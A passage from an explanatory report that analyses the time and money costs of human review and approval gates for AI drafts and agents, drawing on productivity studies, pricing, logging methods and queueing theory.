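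These gaps remove the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. Based on conversations with participants, it also believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The minutes had also become harder to count. Timing each task assumes that a person does one thing at a time, and some developers now worked on one task while an agent worked on another. They could not easily say how much time each task had taken.

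METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and setting the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would probably lead to even more refusals.

An experiment on approval gates would have a similar problem. Programmers who are used to letting an agent run may refuse to go back to approving each step, so participants would tend to be those who mind the gate least, and the result would understate the gate's cost.

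### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work, which METR considers closer to what matters, were between 1.4 and 2. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

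METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported on two or more questions that AI had raised their value at least tenfold. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

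Another approach uses coding agents' logs. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, produced by seven METR staff. The method divides the time a task would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

For the time with AI, the researcher split each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several sessions were active in it. For the time without AI, one language model summarized each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. Failed attempts and time spent setting up the agent counted as zero.

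The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another, and the person with the highest ratio was also the one who ran the most agents at once. The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff had become, for several reasons:

- Some of the work would never have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests, it made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.
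- People turn to AI for the tasks it does well, and the transcripts leave out everything else. If someone works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, they are only 2.5 times as productive overall.
- The model's estimates were usually longer than people's own. The researcher had 34 human estimates to check against, and the model was typically within a factor of two or three.
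- The staff specialize, so they would have finished many of these tasks faster than the generic engineer the model had in mind.

Several staff members estimated their own speedup on a few days' work, and every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. Self-reports overstated AI's benefit in the 2025 trial, so the transcript method may overstate it considerably.

Ten-minute windows also measure review time poorly. If the claims office used them, a reviewer who spent 54 minutes reading nine drafts and then approved them all at once would be credited with only 10 minutes, because all the approval messages would fall in one window. A reviewer who approved all nine within a minute without reading them would also be credited with 10 minutes.

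### Logs in medicine

Hospitals have a longer record of measuring work from logs, because electronic health records store the time of every action. In *Tethered to the EHR* (2017), Brian Arndt and colleagues analyzed three years of logs from 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and checked the logs against direct observation. The doctors spent 355 minutes of an 11.4-hour working day in the record system, including 85 minutes on their inboxes and 86 minutes outside clinic hours.

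The same kind of log can measure an approval gate. Some health systems have AI draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor must edit, send or discard each draft. In a 2024 study, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues at the University of California San Diego randomly assigned 25 doctors to get the drafts immediately and 27 to get them later, and compared them with 70 other doctors. Access to the drafts raised the time doctors spent reading messages by 21.8%. The time they spent replying fell by 5.9%, but the confidence interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so it may not have changed. Replies grew 17.9% longer. Doctors probably spent the extra reading time checking the drafts.

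Also in 2024, Patricia Garcia and colleagues at Stanford followed 162 clinicians for five weeks after they gained access to AI drafts. The clinicians used the drafts for about 20% of replies. Their logged time reading and writing did not change, yet they reported a lighter workload and less burnout. The study had no control group, so something else may explain the improvement. But the result resembles that of METR's trial, in that the tool seemed to make the work feel easier without saving time.

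Software that logs review time needs a rule for when a person has stopped working. Suppose the claims reviewer spends six minutes on a draft, four of them reading a medical report without touching the mouse. If the software stops the clock after 30 seconds without activity, it records about two and a half minutes. If it waits ten minutes, it records all six, but it also counts most coffee breaks as review. Two offices with identical reviewers could report very different review times because their software uses different cutoffs.

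### Time to approval and nominal review

Many systems store only the time when a draft was ready and the time when somebody approved it. The difference between them includes the time the draft spent waiting for review. If a draft is ready at 9:00, and the reviewer opens it at 11:30 and approves it at 11:36, the time to approval is 156 minutes, but the review took 6. If the reviewer is paid $1 a minute, using the time to approval would put the labor cost of that decision at $156 instead of $6.

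A short time to approval doesn't show that the review was efficient. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for tests and procedures that did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

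At 1.2 seconds a claim, a doctor cannot have read the patient's file. Each denial officially had a medical reviewer, and an account of labor costs would show a very cheap approval step. It was cheap because nobody was doing the review, so its cost per decision can't be used to estimate what real review would cost.

Longer times are harder to interpret. Six minutes on a draft may mean six minutes of reading or a phone call with the draft open on the screen. Even a reviewer who reads for the whole time may miss the part that matters. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it opened the line of the financial statement that exposed the mistake. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where it never opened that line. A record of which documents a reviewer opened can therefore be more informative than the total time. A reviewer may open a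 document without reading it, but cannot have checked the draft against evidence they never opened.

### What a sound log records

A log that can support a cost estimate needs at least four measures.

Queue age is the time between a draft being ready and the reviewer opening it. Recording it separately keeps waiting time out of the labor cost.

Active time is the time a reviewer spends interacting with the draft, with a stated rule for how to count periods of inactivity. The log should record active time for every draft, because an office that stores only an average cannot calculate a different average later. It should also record which documents the reviewer opened.

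The override rate is the share of drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to record but hard to interpret. An alert reviewer at the claims office should override about 1.2% of drafts, or a little less than one a day, and will override nothing on about two days in five. Distinguishing this reviewer from one who approves everything takes several weeks of data, and a low rate might only mean that the system rarely makes mistakes.

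The office can test reviewers with planted errors. It occasionally puts a draft with a known mistake into the queue, checks whether the reviewer catches it, and withdraws the draft before it takes effect. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers, assuming that none of them rejects a correct draft.

| Reviewer | Active minutes logged per draft | Override rate on real drafts | Planted errors caught |
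|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every draft | 6 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Approves in batches without reading | Almost 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves each draft open while doing something else | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Reads every draft, from a system that makes no mistakes | 6 | 0% | 60% |

Only the planted errors separate careful reviewers from careless ones in every case. A reviewer who leaves each draft open without reading it can log as many minutes as one who reads every draft, and can have the same override rate as a careful reviewer whose system makes no mistakes.

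Planting errors takes reviewers' time as well. Two planted drafts a day would add 12 minutes of review, or $12. After five weeks the office would have 50 results. If the reviewer had caught 30 of the errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 74%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a reviewer who reads nothing, but too rough to detect a modest decline in care.

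The choice of planted errors also affects the result. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewers caught figures copied from another company 89% of the time if they looked anything up. They caught other kinds of wrong figure only 44% to 67% of the time. Lijo warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, so the office should model them on mistakes its own system has made.

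## Waiting time and what delay costs

An office can log queue age to measure how long drafts wait for a reviewer. The cost of that wait depends on who is waiting and what else they could be doing.

### Three kinds of waiting

If a person has nothing else to do while the model works, the employer pays their full wage for the wait. A claims reviewer who started each run by hand and watched it would lose 2 minutes, or $2, on every draft. The office avoids this by running the next draft while the reviewer reads the current one. Developers in METR's 2025 trial, who worked alongside their AI tools, spent about 4% of their time waiting for them.

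When the system waits at a gate for a person, the wait adds very little to the computing bill. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent's session, and only while the session is running. Time spent waiting for a person's confirmation is free, so a session that waits from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. incurs no hosting charge for those hours.

A late approval can still raise the bill indirectly. An agent rereads its record of the work at every step, and Anthropic discounts text it has recently stored in a cache. If an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 has built up a record of 200,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), rereading it from the cache costs $0.04. The standard cache expires after five minutes, and storing the record again costs $1.00. An approval that arrives after six minutes therefore costs $0.96 more than one that arrives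 after four.

The customer waits for the whole process, including the run, the queue and the review. At the claims office, the customer's 8 minutes include the model's 2 and the reviewer's 6, so adding all three figures would count the same minutes twice. Costs that fall on different people, such as the reviewer's wages and whatever the customer loses by waiting, can be added.

### Cost of delay and the critical path

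The cost of delay is the value lost for each hour that a result is late. If the rate is constant:

loss = cost of delay × hours late

The rate at which delay does harm often changes over time. A late insurance payment may do a claimant little harm for a week, then a great deal on the day the rent is due. A bid loses all its value once the deadline passes.

A delay at one step does not always make the result late. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, and its length determines when the whole job finishes. Project planners have used the idea since the late 1950s. A step outside this chain has slack, which is the time it can slip without moving the finish:

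hours late = delay at the gate − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)

Suppose the claims office sends out all its payments at 5 p.m. each day. Drafts approved at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. are paid together, so the extra four hours don't delay the money. A draft approved at 5:10 p.m. is paid the next day, so a ten-minute delay in approval can make the customer wait another 24 hours. The average time to approval would not show either effect.

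### An approval that waits overnight

If an agent asks for approval at 6 p.m. and the person answers at 9 a.m., the system is idle for 15 hours, but the loss is usually smaller than that.

Suppose the agent stops for approval at 6 p.m. with four hours of work left. Without the gate, it would have finished at 10 p.m., but nobody would have looked at the result until 9 a.m. With the gate, it resumes at 9 a.m. and finishes at 1 p.m., so the result is four hours late. If the agent had 20 minutes of work left, the result would be 20 minutes late. When nobody needs the result before morning, an overnight wait makes it late by the time the remaining work takes, up to the length of the night.

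But a customer waiting in another time zone could lose the full 15 hours, and so could the users of a website that is down.

### A ten-minute wait filled with other work

A person might start a ten-minute run and do other work until it ends. If that work is just as useful, the waiting costs nothing. If only seven of the ten minutes are useful, the three lost minutes cost $3 at the claims reviewer's pay. Any time lost in changing tasks is a switching cost.

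A person who does other work during the wait can still delay the result by returning late. If the wait is 10 minutes and they return after 25, they add 15 minutes to the elapsed time. Whether this matters depends on what the result is needed for. The employer avoids paying for idle time, but a customer who needs the answer gets it no sooner.

### A fraud block

Seconds can matter when a bank suspects that a thief is using a customer's card. Suppose a thief can spend $200 a minute and one flagged payment in five is a real theft. If a reviewer has to approve each block and takes 6 minutes, a real thief can spend $1,200 in that time, so the average loss is $240 per flag.

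The bank could instead freeze the card immediately and have the reviewer decide whether to lift the freeze. The reviewer does the same amount of work, but the four in five customers who are honest now wait 6 minutes for a working card. Freezing first is better unless that wait costs each of them more than $300. Putting the approval gate after a reversible action removes most of the cost of delay and still leaves the decision to a person.

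A faster model would not solve the bank's problem if the reviewer still had to act first. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists suspicious transactions among the uses for a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its normal speed, which implies a normal speed of about 54 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, a 1,500-token analysis would take 2 seconds instead of 28, but with a six-minute review the total would fall only from 6 minutes 28 seconds to 6 minutes 2 seconds.

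### What buyers pay for speed

AI companies sell the same model at different speeds, so their price lists offer some evidence of what a saved minute is worth. Batch processing costs the least and returns results later. Fast mode, which OpenAI called Priority processing until July 30, 2026, is the most expensive option with a published price. The table gives prices per million output tokens from Anthropic's list and OpenAI's *Pricing*.

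| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10 | $20 | $40 |

Both companies charge twice the standard price for fast mode and half the standard price for batch. They advertise fast mode as up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes the Sol prices as promotional and guarantees them only until November 21, 2026.

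GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode charges about 11 cents extra for each minute it saves. At standard speed, the model writes about 3,200 tokens in a minute, which cost 6.4 cents. Fast mode delivers the same tokens in 0.4 minutes for an extra 6.4 cents, saving 0.6 minutes. If the real speedup were only 1.5 times, each saved minute would cost about 19 cents.

Fast mode also doubles the price of input tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, at a token cost of $0.50. If Opus writes as fast as Sol, the writing takes less than 5 minutes of the hour, and much of the rest presumably goes on running commands and tests. Fast mode would add $0.50 and shorten the session by about 2.8 minutes, to 57 minutes, at 18 cents for each minute saved.

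People who buy fast mode must think a saved minute is worth at least this price. We can infer much less from the price about how everyone else values time. A programmer who declines may be doing other work during the run, or may not know that the option exists. Other people may want more speed than they can buy, since OpenAI launched Ultrafast only for a select group of customers. Batch buyers, on the other hand, show that waiting costs them little. If the claims office could halve its $0.50 run cost by drafting overnight, doing so would make sense only if a night's delay cost less than 25 cents per claim.

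The seller's costs also affect the price. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in early 2026, it charged six times the standard rate, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. It now charges twice the standard rate, though the value of users' time did not fall by two-thirds in those months. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic advised using fast mode for live debugging and standard mode for long autonomous runs. This fits the definition of delay cost, since a person is usually waiting only during live debugging.

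These prices are for the model's time. A company can use them to price an approval that sits in somebody's inbox only if the same person would have been waiting in the same way.

### Official values of waiting time

Transport economists have been pricing delay for longer, because they have to decide whether a faster road or rail line is worth building. They infer the value of time partly from choices, such as whether drivers pay a toll to avoid a slower route. The US Department of Transportation's guidance on the value of travel time, revised in 2016, values business travel at what the employer pays for the hour, including benefits. It values local personal travel at half of median hourly household income, or $13.60 an hour in 2015 dollars. Time spent waiting, walking or changing vehicles on a personal trip is valued at the full hourly income, about $27.20.

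The waiting rate is twice as high because people will give up more to avoid standing at a bus stop than to avoid sitting on the bus. By this standard, avoiding a minute of waiting is worth about 45 cents, roughly four times the 11 cents that fast mode charges to save one. Fast mode would then be a bargain for anyone who sits and waits, but many users who decline it are probably not doing that.

The same distinction matters for customers. A claimant who holds on the phone for the office's 8 minutes loses about $3.60 at the official rate of $27.20 an hour. The review accounts for $2.70 of that, which would raise the cost of the gate from $6 to $8.70. A claimant who goes home and expects an email loses far less. Applying the official rate to a 15-hour overnight wait would give $408, but this would wrongly count the evening and a night's sleep as lost time. The rate suits only time taken up by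 waiting. It does not cover the harm done by a late payment or a frozen card, which needs its own estimate.

### What happens when a gate goes away

The case for removing per-action gates is strongest when they stop the work often. The time for a run with regular stops is:

elapsed time = working time + number of stops × average response time

In an illustrative case, an agent has an hour of work to do, stops every 3 minutes and waits 2 minutes for each answer. It makes 20 stops and takes 100 minutes. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions under the automated approval mode as under the old default. If the agent in the example worked nine times as long between stops, it would stop every 27 minutes and finish the same job in about 64 minutes.

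Longer stretches of work do not prove that people get more done. Anthropic reports a 25% gain in pull requests among users of auto mode, but gives no method, time period or number of users, and does not say whether it adjusted for differences between users and non-users.

Those differences could produce the whole 25%. In a group with equal numbers of heavy and light users, heavy users might ship twice as many pull requests, and two-thirds of them might turn on auto mode, compared with one-third of light users. The average auto mode user would then ship 25% more than the average user without it, even if the mode had no effect on anybody. The assumed difference in adoption is plausible, because Anthropic's earlier data showed experienced users choosing full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones.

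The type of work may also differ between modes. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that they leave auto mode and check each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on the engineer's behalf. Users may save manual approval for delicate jobs, which would produce fewer pull requests per day under any mode.

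Selection could also hide some of auto mode's benefit. Someone who already clicked "don't ask again" on most prompts gains little from it, and Anthropic says 62% of users had done this for shell commands or had bypassed permissions altogether. A comparison with these users would understate the burden of approval prompts on people who still answer them.

Anthropic's change of default on August 14, 2026 may allow a better test. Many Team users switched to auto mode without choosing it, while the mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers, whom Anthropic planned to switch about a month later. Anthropic has the data to compare the change in Team users' output after that date with the change among Enterprise users. This would remove much of the selection bias, although the two groups may have been on different trends.

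Even if pull requests really rose by 25%, value would probably rise by less, because the easiest extra work is often the least useful. If a team ships 125 pull requests instead of 100 and the extra ones are worth half as much as the rest, value rises by 12.5%. Someone must also review the 25 extra pull requests, which would cost $500 at 20 minutes each and $1 a minute. So the 25% figure is weak evidence that per-action approval reduces output, and it can't be used to estimate the cost gap.

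### Why a stop in a long run costs more

The overnight example shows that a stop delays more work when more remains to be done after it, and the amount of work an agent can do without help has grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

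These are hours of human work, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The table assumes they are four times as fast and that the agent stops for approval halfway through, at 6 p.m.

| | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task for a skilled person | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| Agent's running time | 15 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| Work left at the stop | 7.5 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |
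| Finished without the gate | 6:08 p.m. | 9:22 p.m. |
| Finished if approval comes at 9 a.m. | 9:08 a.m. | 12:22 p.m. |

An agent's question left unanswered overnight delayed someone who starts work at 9 a.m. by about 8 minutes in 2025, and now delays them by most of a morning. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review. If it had stopped for permission at 10:30 p.m. and waited until 9 a.m. for an answer, it would have finished around 3:30 the next afternoon.

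A stop can also save time by catching a run that has gone wrong, and a model working at its 50% horizon fails half the time. During the day, a person who notices the problem halfway through can restart the work hours earlier. Overnight, this advantage largely disappears because the person discovers the failure at 9 a.m. with or without the gate, so the extra hours of failed work waste only computing. A gate is still useful at night if the agent might do something irreversible.

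Asking for approval at the start avoids much of the delay. If a person spends ten minutes approving a plan at 5:50 p.m., the agent can work through the night, stopping only for irreversible steps the plan did not cover.

The table probably exaggerates how much ordinary work behaves this way. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's measure using other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

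The long runs at Nuro fit this pattern, since those agents try to improve a score they can measure themselves. At Gusto, the engineer who switches out of auto mode for production infrastructure works with Claude in bursts of about twenty minutes. If a request went unanswered at the end of the day, that engineer's result would be delayed by at most twenty minutes the next morning, even if the model could handle much longer tasks.

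## Queues: how review load becomes delay

An agent that stops for approval at night waits because the reviewer has gone home, but during the day it usually waits because the reviewer is busy with earlier work. In the claims office, the reviewer has 48 minutes a day to spare, yet the average draft spends much longer in line than under review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why.

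### One reviewer, one line

The arrival rate, written λ (lambda), is the number of drafts that come in per hour, which is 9 at the claims office. The mean review time, S, is 6 minutes, so the reviewer can handle at most 10 drafts an hour. Utilization, the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up, is the product of the two:

ρ = λ × S = 9 × 0.1 hours = 0.9

If a draft arrived exactly every 6 minutes and 40 seconds and every review took exactly 6 minutes, no draft would wait. Lines form because several claims may arrive together or one may need a long review. The reviewer can't use quiet spells to work ahead on claims that haven't arrived. On average, the reviewer can finish only one more draft an hour than comes in, so a backlog of five drafts takes about five hours to clear.

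The standard formula for a single reviewer assumes that drafts arrive at random, so that a new one is equally likely in any minute whatever happened before. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long, in the pattern statisticians call an exponential distribution. The mean wait before review is then

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × S

At the claims office this is 0.9 / 0.1 × 6, or 54 minutes.

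| Drafts an hour | Utilization | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

The term 1 − ρ is the share of the day the reviewer has free. When it halves, the wait roughly doubles, and as it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. Time-driven costing counts the reviewer's 48 free minutes as unused capacity, but they keep the wait at 54 minutes. Filling them with more drafts would lower the labor cost per draft but make every customer wait longer.

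Small changes in review work therefore have large effects on delay. Planting two test errors a day raises utilization to 92.5% and the mean wait to 74 minutes. Shortening each review from 6 minutes to 5.5, perhaps with a better display, would cut the mean wait to 26 minutes. Lijo's formula put the best checking time for this office at 7.3 minutes a draft. At that pace, an hour's nine drafts would take almost 66 minutes to review, so a single reviewer would fall further behind every hour.

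These figures count only working hours and assume that the office carries its backlog overnight. On an average evening, about eight drafts are still waiting when the reviewer leaves at 5 p.m., and each waits another 16 hours until the reviewer returns at 9 a.m. Spread over the day's 72 drafts, that adds 1.8 hours of clock time to the average wait. An office that started every morning with an empty line would have an average wait well below 54 minutes, because at 90% utilization a line takes about a working week to build up to its long-run average.

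Including 2 minutes for the run and 6 for the review, the average decision now takes 62 minutes of working time, compared with 8 when the reviewer is free and 2 in the ungated system. An unaided person needs 60 minutes to make the decision, but claims would also have to wait in an unaided office. Handling nine claims an hour would require at least ten people, and with exactly ten the mean wait would be about 40 minutes, for a total of 100.

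### Why uneven reviews lengthen the line

Review times rarely follow the exponential pattern. In the early 1930s, Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out a formula that covers any pattern, and *The M/G/1 system*, a textbook chapter on production queues, derives it in a few steps.

A newly arrived draft waits for the review in progress to finish, if there is one, and then for the review of every draft ahead of it. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ. If R is the average time left in the review under way, and L the average number of drafts in line, then

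wait = L × S + ρ × R

A result called Little's law says that the average number in line equals the arrival rate times the average wait (at the claims office, 9 drafts an hour × 0.9 hours, or 8.1 drafts). Substituting this for L gives

wait = ρ × R / (1 − ρ)

The remaining task is to find R. If every review took 6 minutes, a draft that arrived during one would find 3 minutes left on average. But suppose half the reviews take 2 minutes and half take 10. The average is still 6, but a draft is five times as likely to arrive during a long review as during a short one, because long reviews fill five times as much of the day. The average time left is then 4.3 minutes. In general,

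R = (1 + c²) / 2 × S

where c² measures how uneven the reviews are. It is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean, so it is 0 when all reviews take equally long and 1 for the exponential pattern. The full Pollaczek–Khinchine formula is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

The three terms represent congestion, unevenness and the length of a typical review. At the claims office, the mean wait is 27 minutes if every review takes exactly 6 minutes, 39 minutes if reviews take 2 or 10 minutes, and 54 minutes under the exponential pattern. An office can therefore halve the wait by making reviews uniform, without shortening the average review, although forcing a difficult claim into 6 minutes may make the decision less accurate.

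Uneven arrivals affect waiting time as much as uneven reviews do. If the claims arrived in threes at random times, but at the same hourly rate, the average draft would wait 60 minutes longer. For other irregular arrival patterns, engineers use an approximation that John Kingman published in 1961, which replaces 1 + c² with the sum of two measures of unevenness, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for review times.

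### When AI saves time and lengthens the line

So far the claims reviewer has only had to review. In practice, some mistakes that pass review come back as complaints, corrections or appeals, and often to the same people. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to this situation. They compare a team that does every task by hand with a team that reviews AI drafts, and they count the human time a draft takes as

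human time = review + rework, if an error escapes

Most AI drafts need only a short review, but a few come back and take hours. The average time per task can be lower than for manual work even though the times vary much more, and queue length depends on both the average and the variation.

In the main example, a manual task takes an hour on average and varies little (c² = 0.10). An AI draft takes half an hour to review, but an error escapes in 15% of drafts, and the rework takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. AI-assisted work therefore averages 0.85 hours a task, 15% less than manual work, but varies much more (c² = 1.25). With one team handling all the work, the mean waits are as follows.

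| Tasks an hour | Wait, manual | Wait, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Below about 0.76 arrivals an hour, AI saves human time and lengthens the line. Above that rate the manual team is so close to its limit that the 15% saving matters more than the unevenness. AI shortens the line whenever

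(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² by hand) < (manual time / AI time)² × (spare share with AI / spare share by hand)

The left side is the added unevenness, about 2.05 in the example. The right side is how much added unevenness the saving can offset. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the right side is 1.38 × 1.15, or 1.59, which is too little. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it is 3.25, which is enough.

The claims office, where AI cuts the human time from 60 minutes to 6, passes this test easily, but a small amount of rework could still greatly increase its waiting time. If each escaped error brought the same reviewer an hour of extra work, the average draft would need only 29 more seconds, because 0.8% of drafts contain an escaped error. Utilization would rise to 97.2%, and the mean wait would go from 54 minutes to about 4 hours 45 minutes. Roughly three-quarters of the increase would come from the extra load and the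 rest from the greater variation in work per draft.

### All or nothing, and rescuing an overloaded team

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, sending only some tasks to the AI system never gives a shorter wait than the better of sending all or none. The average human time per task and its unevenness both change linearly with the share sent to AI, so the wait only rises or only falls as that share grows, except when sending all and sending none give the same wait, in which case the share makes no difference.

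A different result applies when a team gets more work than it can do by hand, so that its line grows every day. AI can stop the growth only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than manual work, and only if enough tasks go through it. The minimum share is

(arrival rate × manual time − capacity) / (arrival rate × (manual time − AI time))

With the example's figures, a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour and receives 1.1 tasks an hour must send at least 61% of them to AI to stop the queue from growing. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, no share is enough, because the AI-assisted work alone exceeds the team's capacity. Waits can be long even when the queue is not growing. At 1.1 tasks an hour with every task sent to AI, the mean wait is still nearly 14 hours.

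For the claims office, the minimum is 98.8%. One reviewer facing nine claims an hour can decide fewer than one claim a day entirely by hand without the queue growing. If customers demanded that a human decide two claims a day from the start, the office would need a second reviewer.

All of these results depend on whose work is counted. If customers, auditors or another department must fix the errors that get past review, the reviewer's queue looks short because the rework is in someone else's queue. The same model also implies that a reviewer with a long queue should check fewer drafts, a rule that depends on how much a minute of the reviewer's attention is worth when time is short.

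### Weak points in the model

AI can lengthen the wait before work starts, but it shortens the work itself, and a customer cares about the total. Adding the human time in the example (0.85 hours with AI, 1 hour without) to each wait shows that the AI-assisted task finishes later only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive an hour. With these figures, the delay is little more than a minute at most, which is too small for a customer to notice. It would be larger if rework were rarer and more severe.

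The case for all-or-nothing adoption depends on tasks being interchangeable. Suppose that half the tasks in the example are routine and their AI drafts never come back, while AI drafts of the other half come back 30% of the time. The averages are the same as before. If a manager can tell the two kinds apart and sends only the routine ones to AI, the work averages 0.75 hours a task, less than doing every task by hand or every task with AI. When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, the mean wait is 16 minutes, compared with 33 by hand and 42 with AI for everything. Tasks differ in most offices, and Bartolucci and Vivo say that partial adoption becomes worthwhile when they do.

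The model also treats the whole team as one reviewer with a fixed supply of attention. Real teams have junior staff and a few experts, and AI may relieve the juniors while the experts' queue grows. The model assumes random arrivals, but real work comes in bursts around deadlines and releases, which makes waits longer. People may also give up, call again or go elsewhere when the queue is long, so the arrival rate depends on the wait.

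The example's figures are not based on data. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest that an organization could test the model by logging all the human time each task takes, including later corrections. They expect the unevenness of AI-assisted work to be the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on rare, serious failures that may take months to appear.

### Real review queues

The most detailed field evidence comes from software, where companies keep a time-stamped record of every pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

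Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Under a model with a fixed review time, the queue would grow without end. For the slowest tenth of pull requests, the time from first commit to merging or closing rose during 2025 to a peak near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

It came down because fewer pull requests went through careful review:

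| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Slowest tenth, where a person wrote comments | 63 hours | 73 hours, after a peak of 114 |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's reviewers seem to have already been doing as much careful review as they could, and they approved the extra pull requests without it. A company that tracked only overall turnaround time would have concluded that the queue had cleared.

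It is unclear whether this did harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but their measures miss production failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The monthly figures for the slowest tenth are also noisy, and the data come from one company with unusually favorable conditions for AI. The study shows how a queue can disappear from the statistics, but not how often that happens.

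In the same data, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written after the mandate took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests that month, adjusted for size. They also waited about 15% longer for the first review. A queue would slow all work alike, so these differences probably reflect how reviewers treat AI-written code, or how difficult that code is, more than congestion.

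Studies of public code appear to show the opposite. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent closed about ten times faster than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that median merge times were shorter for agent-written pull requests than for human-written ones in every month of the study. But agents' work was also more often merged without review, though the gap was narrowing. Unreviewed changes do not wait in a queue, so short merge times are weak evidence of how long reviewers' queues are. Projects may also give agents easier tasks, and many public repositories have one owner who can merge at will.

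Evidence on whether AI reviewers shorten the queue is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that review by several agents, or review started by an agent, was associated with shorter delays in projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that took up agents quickly. In projects that had rushed to adopt language models, AI participation was associated with longer delays. These associations don't show that AI caused the differences, because projects with long queues may be more likely to bring in AI help.

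### Adding and pooling reviewers

An office with a long review queue can add or share reviewers, reorder the work, review less of it or accept less of it. Each option has a different drawback.

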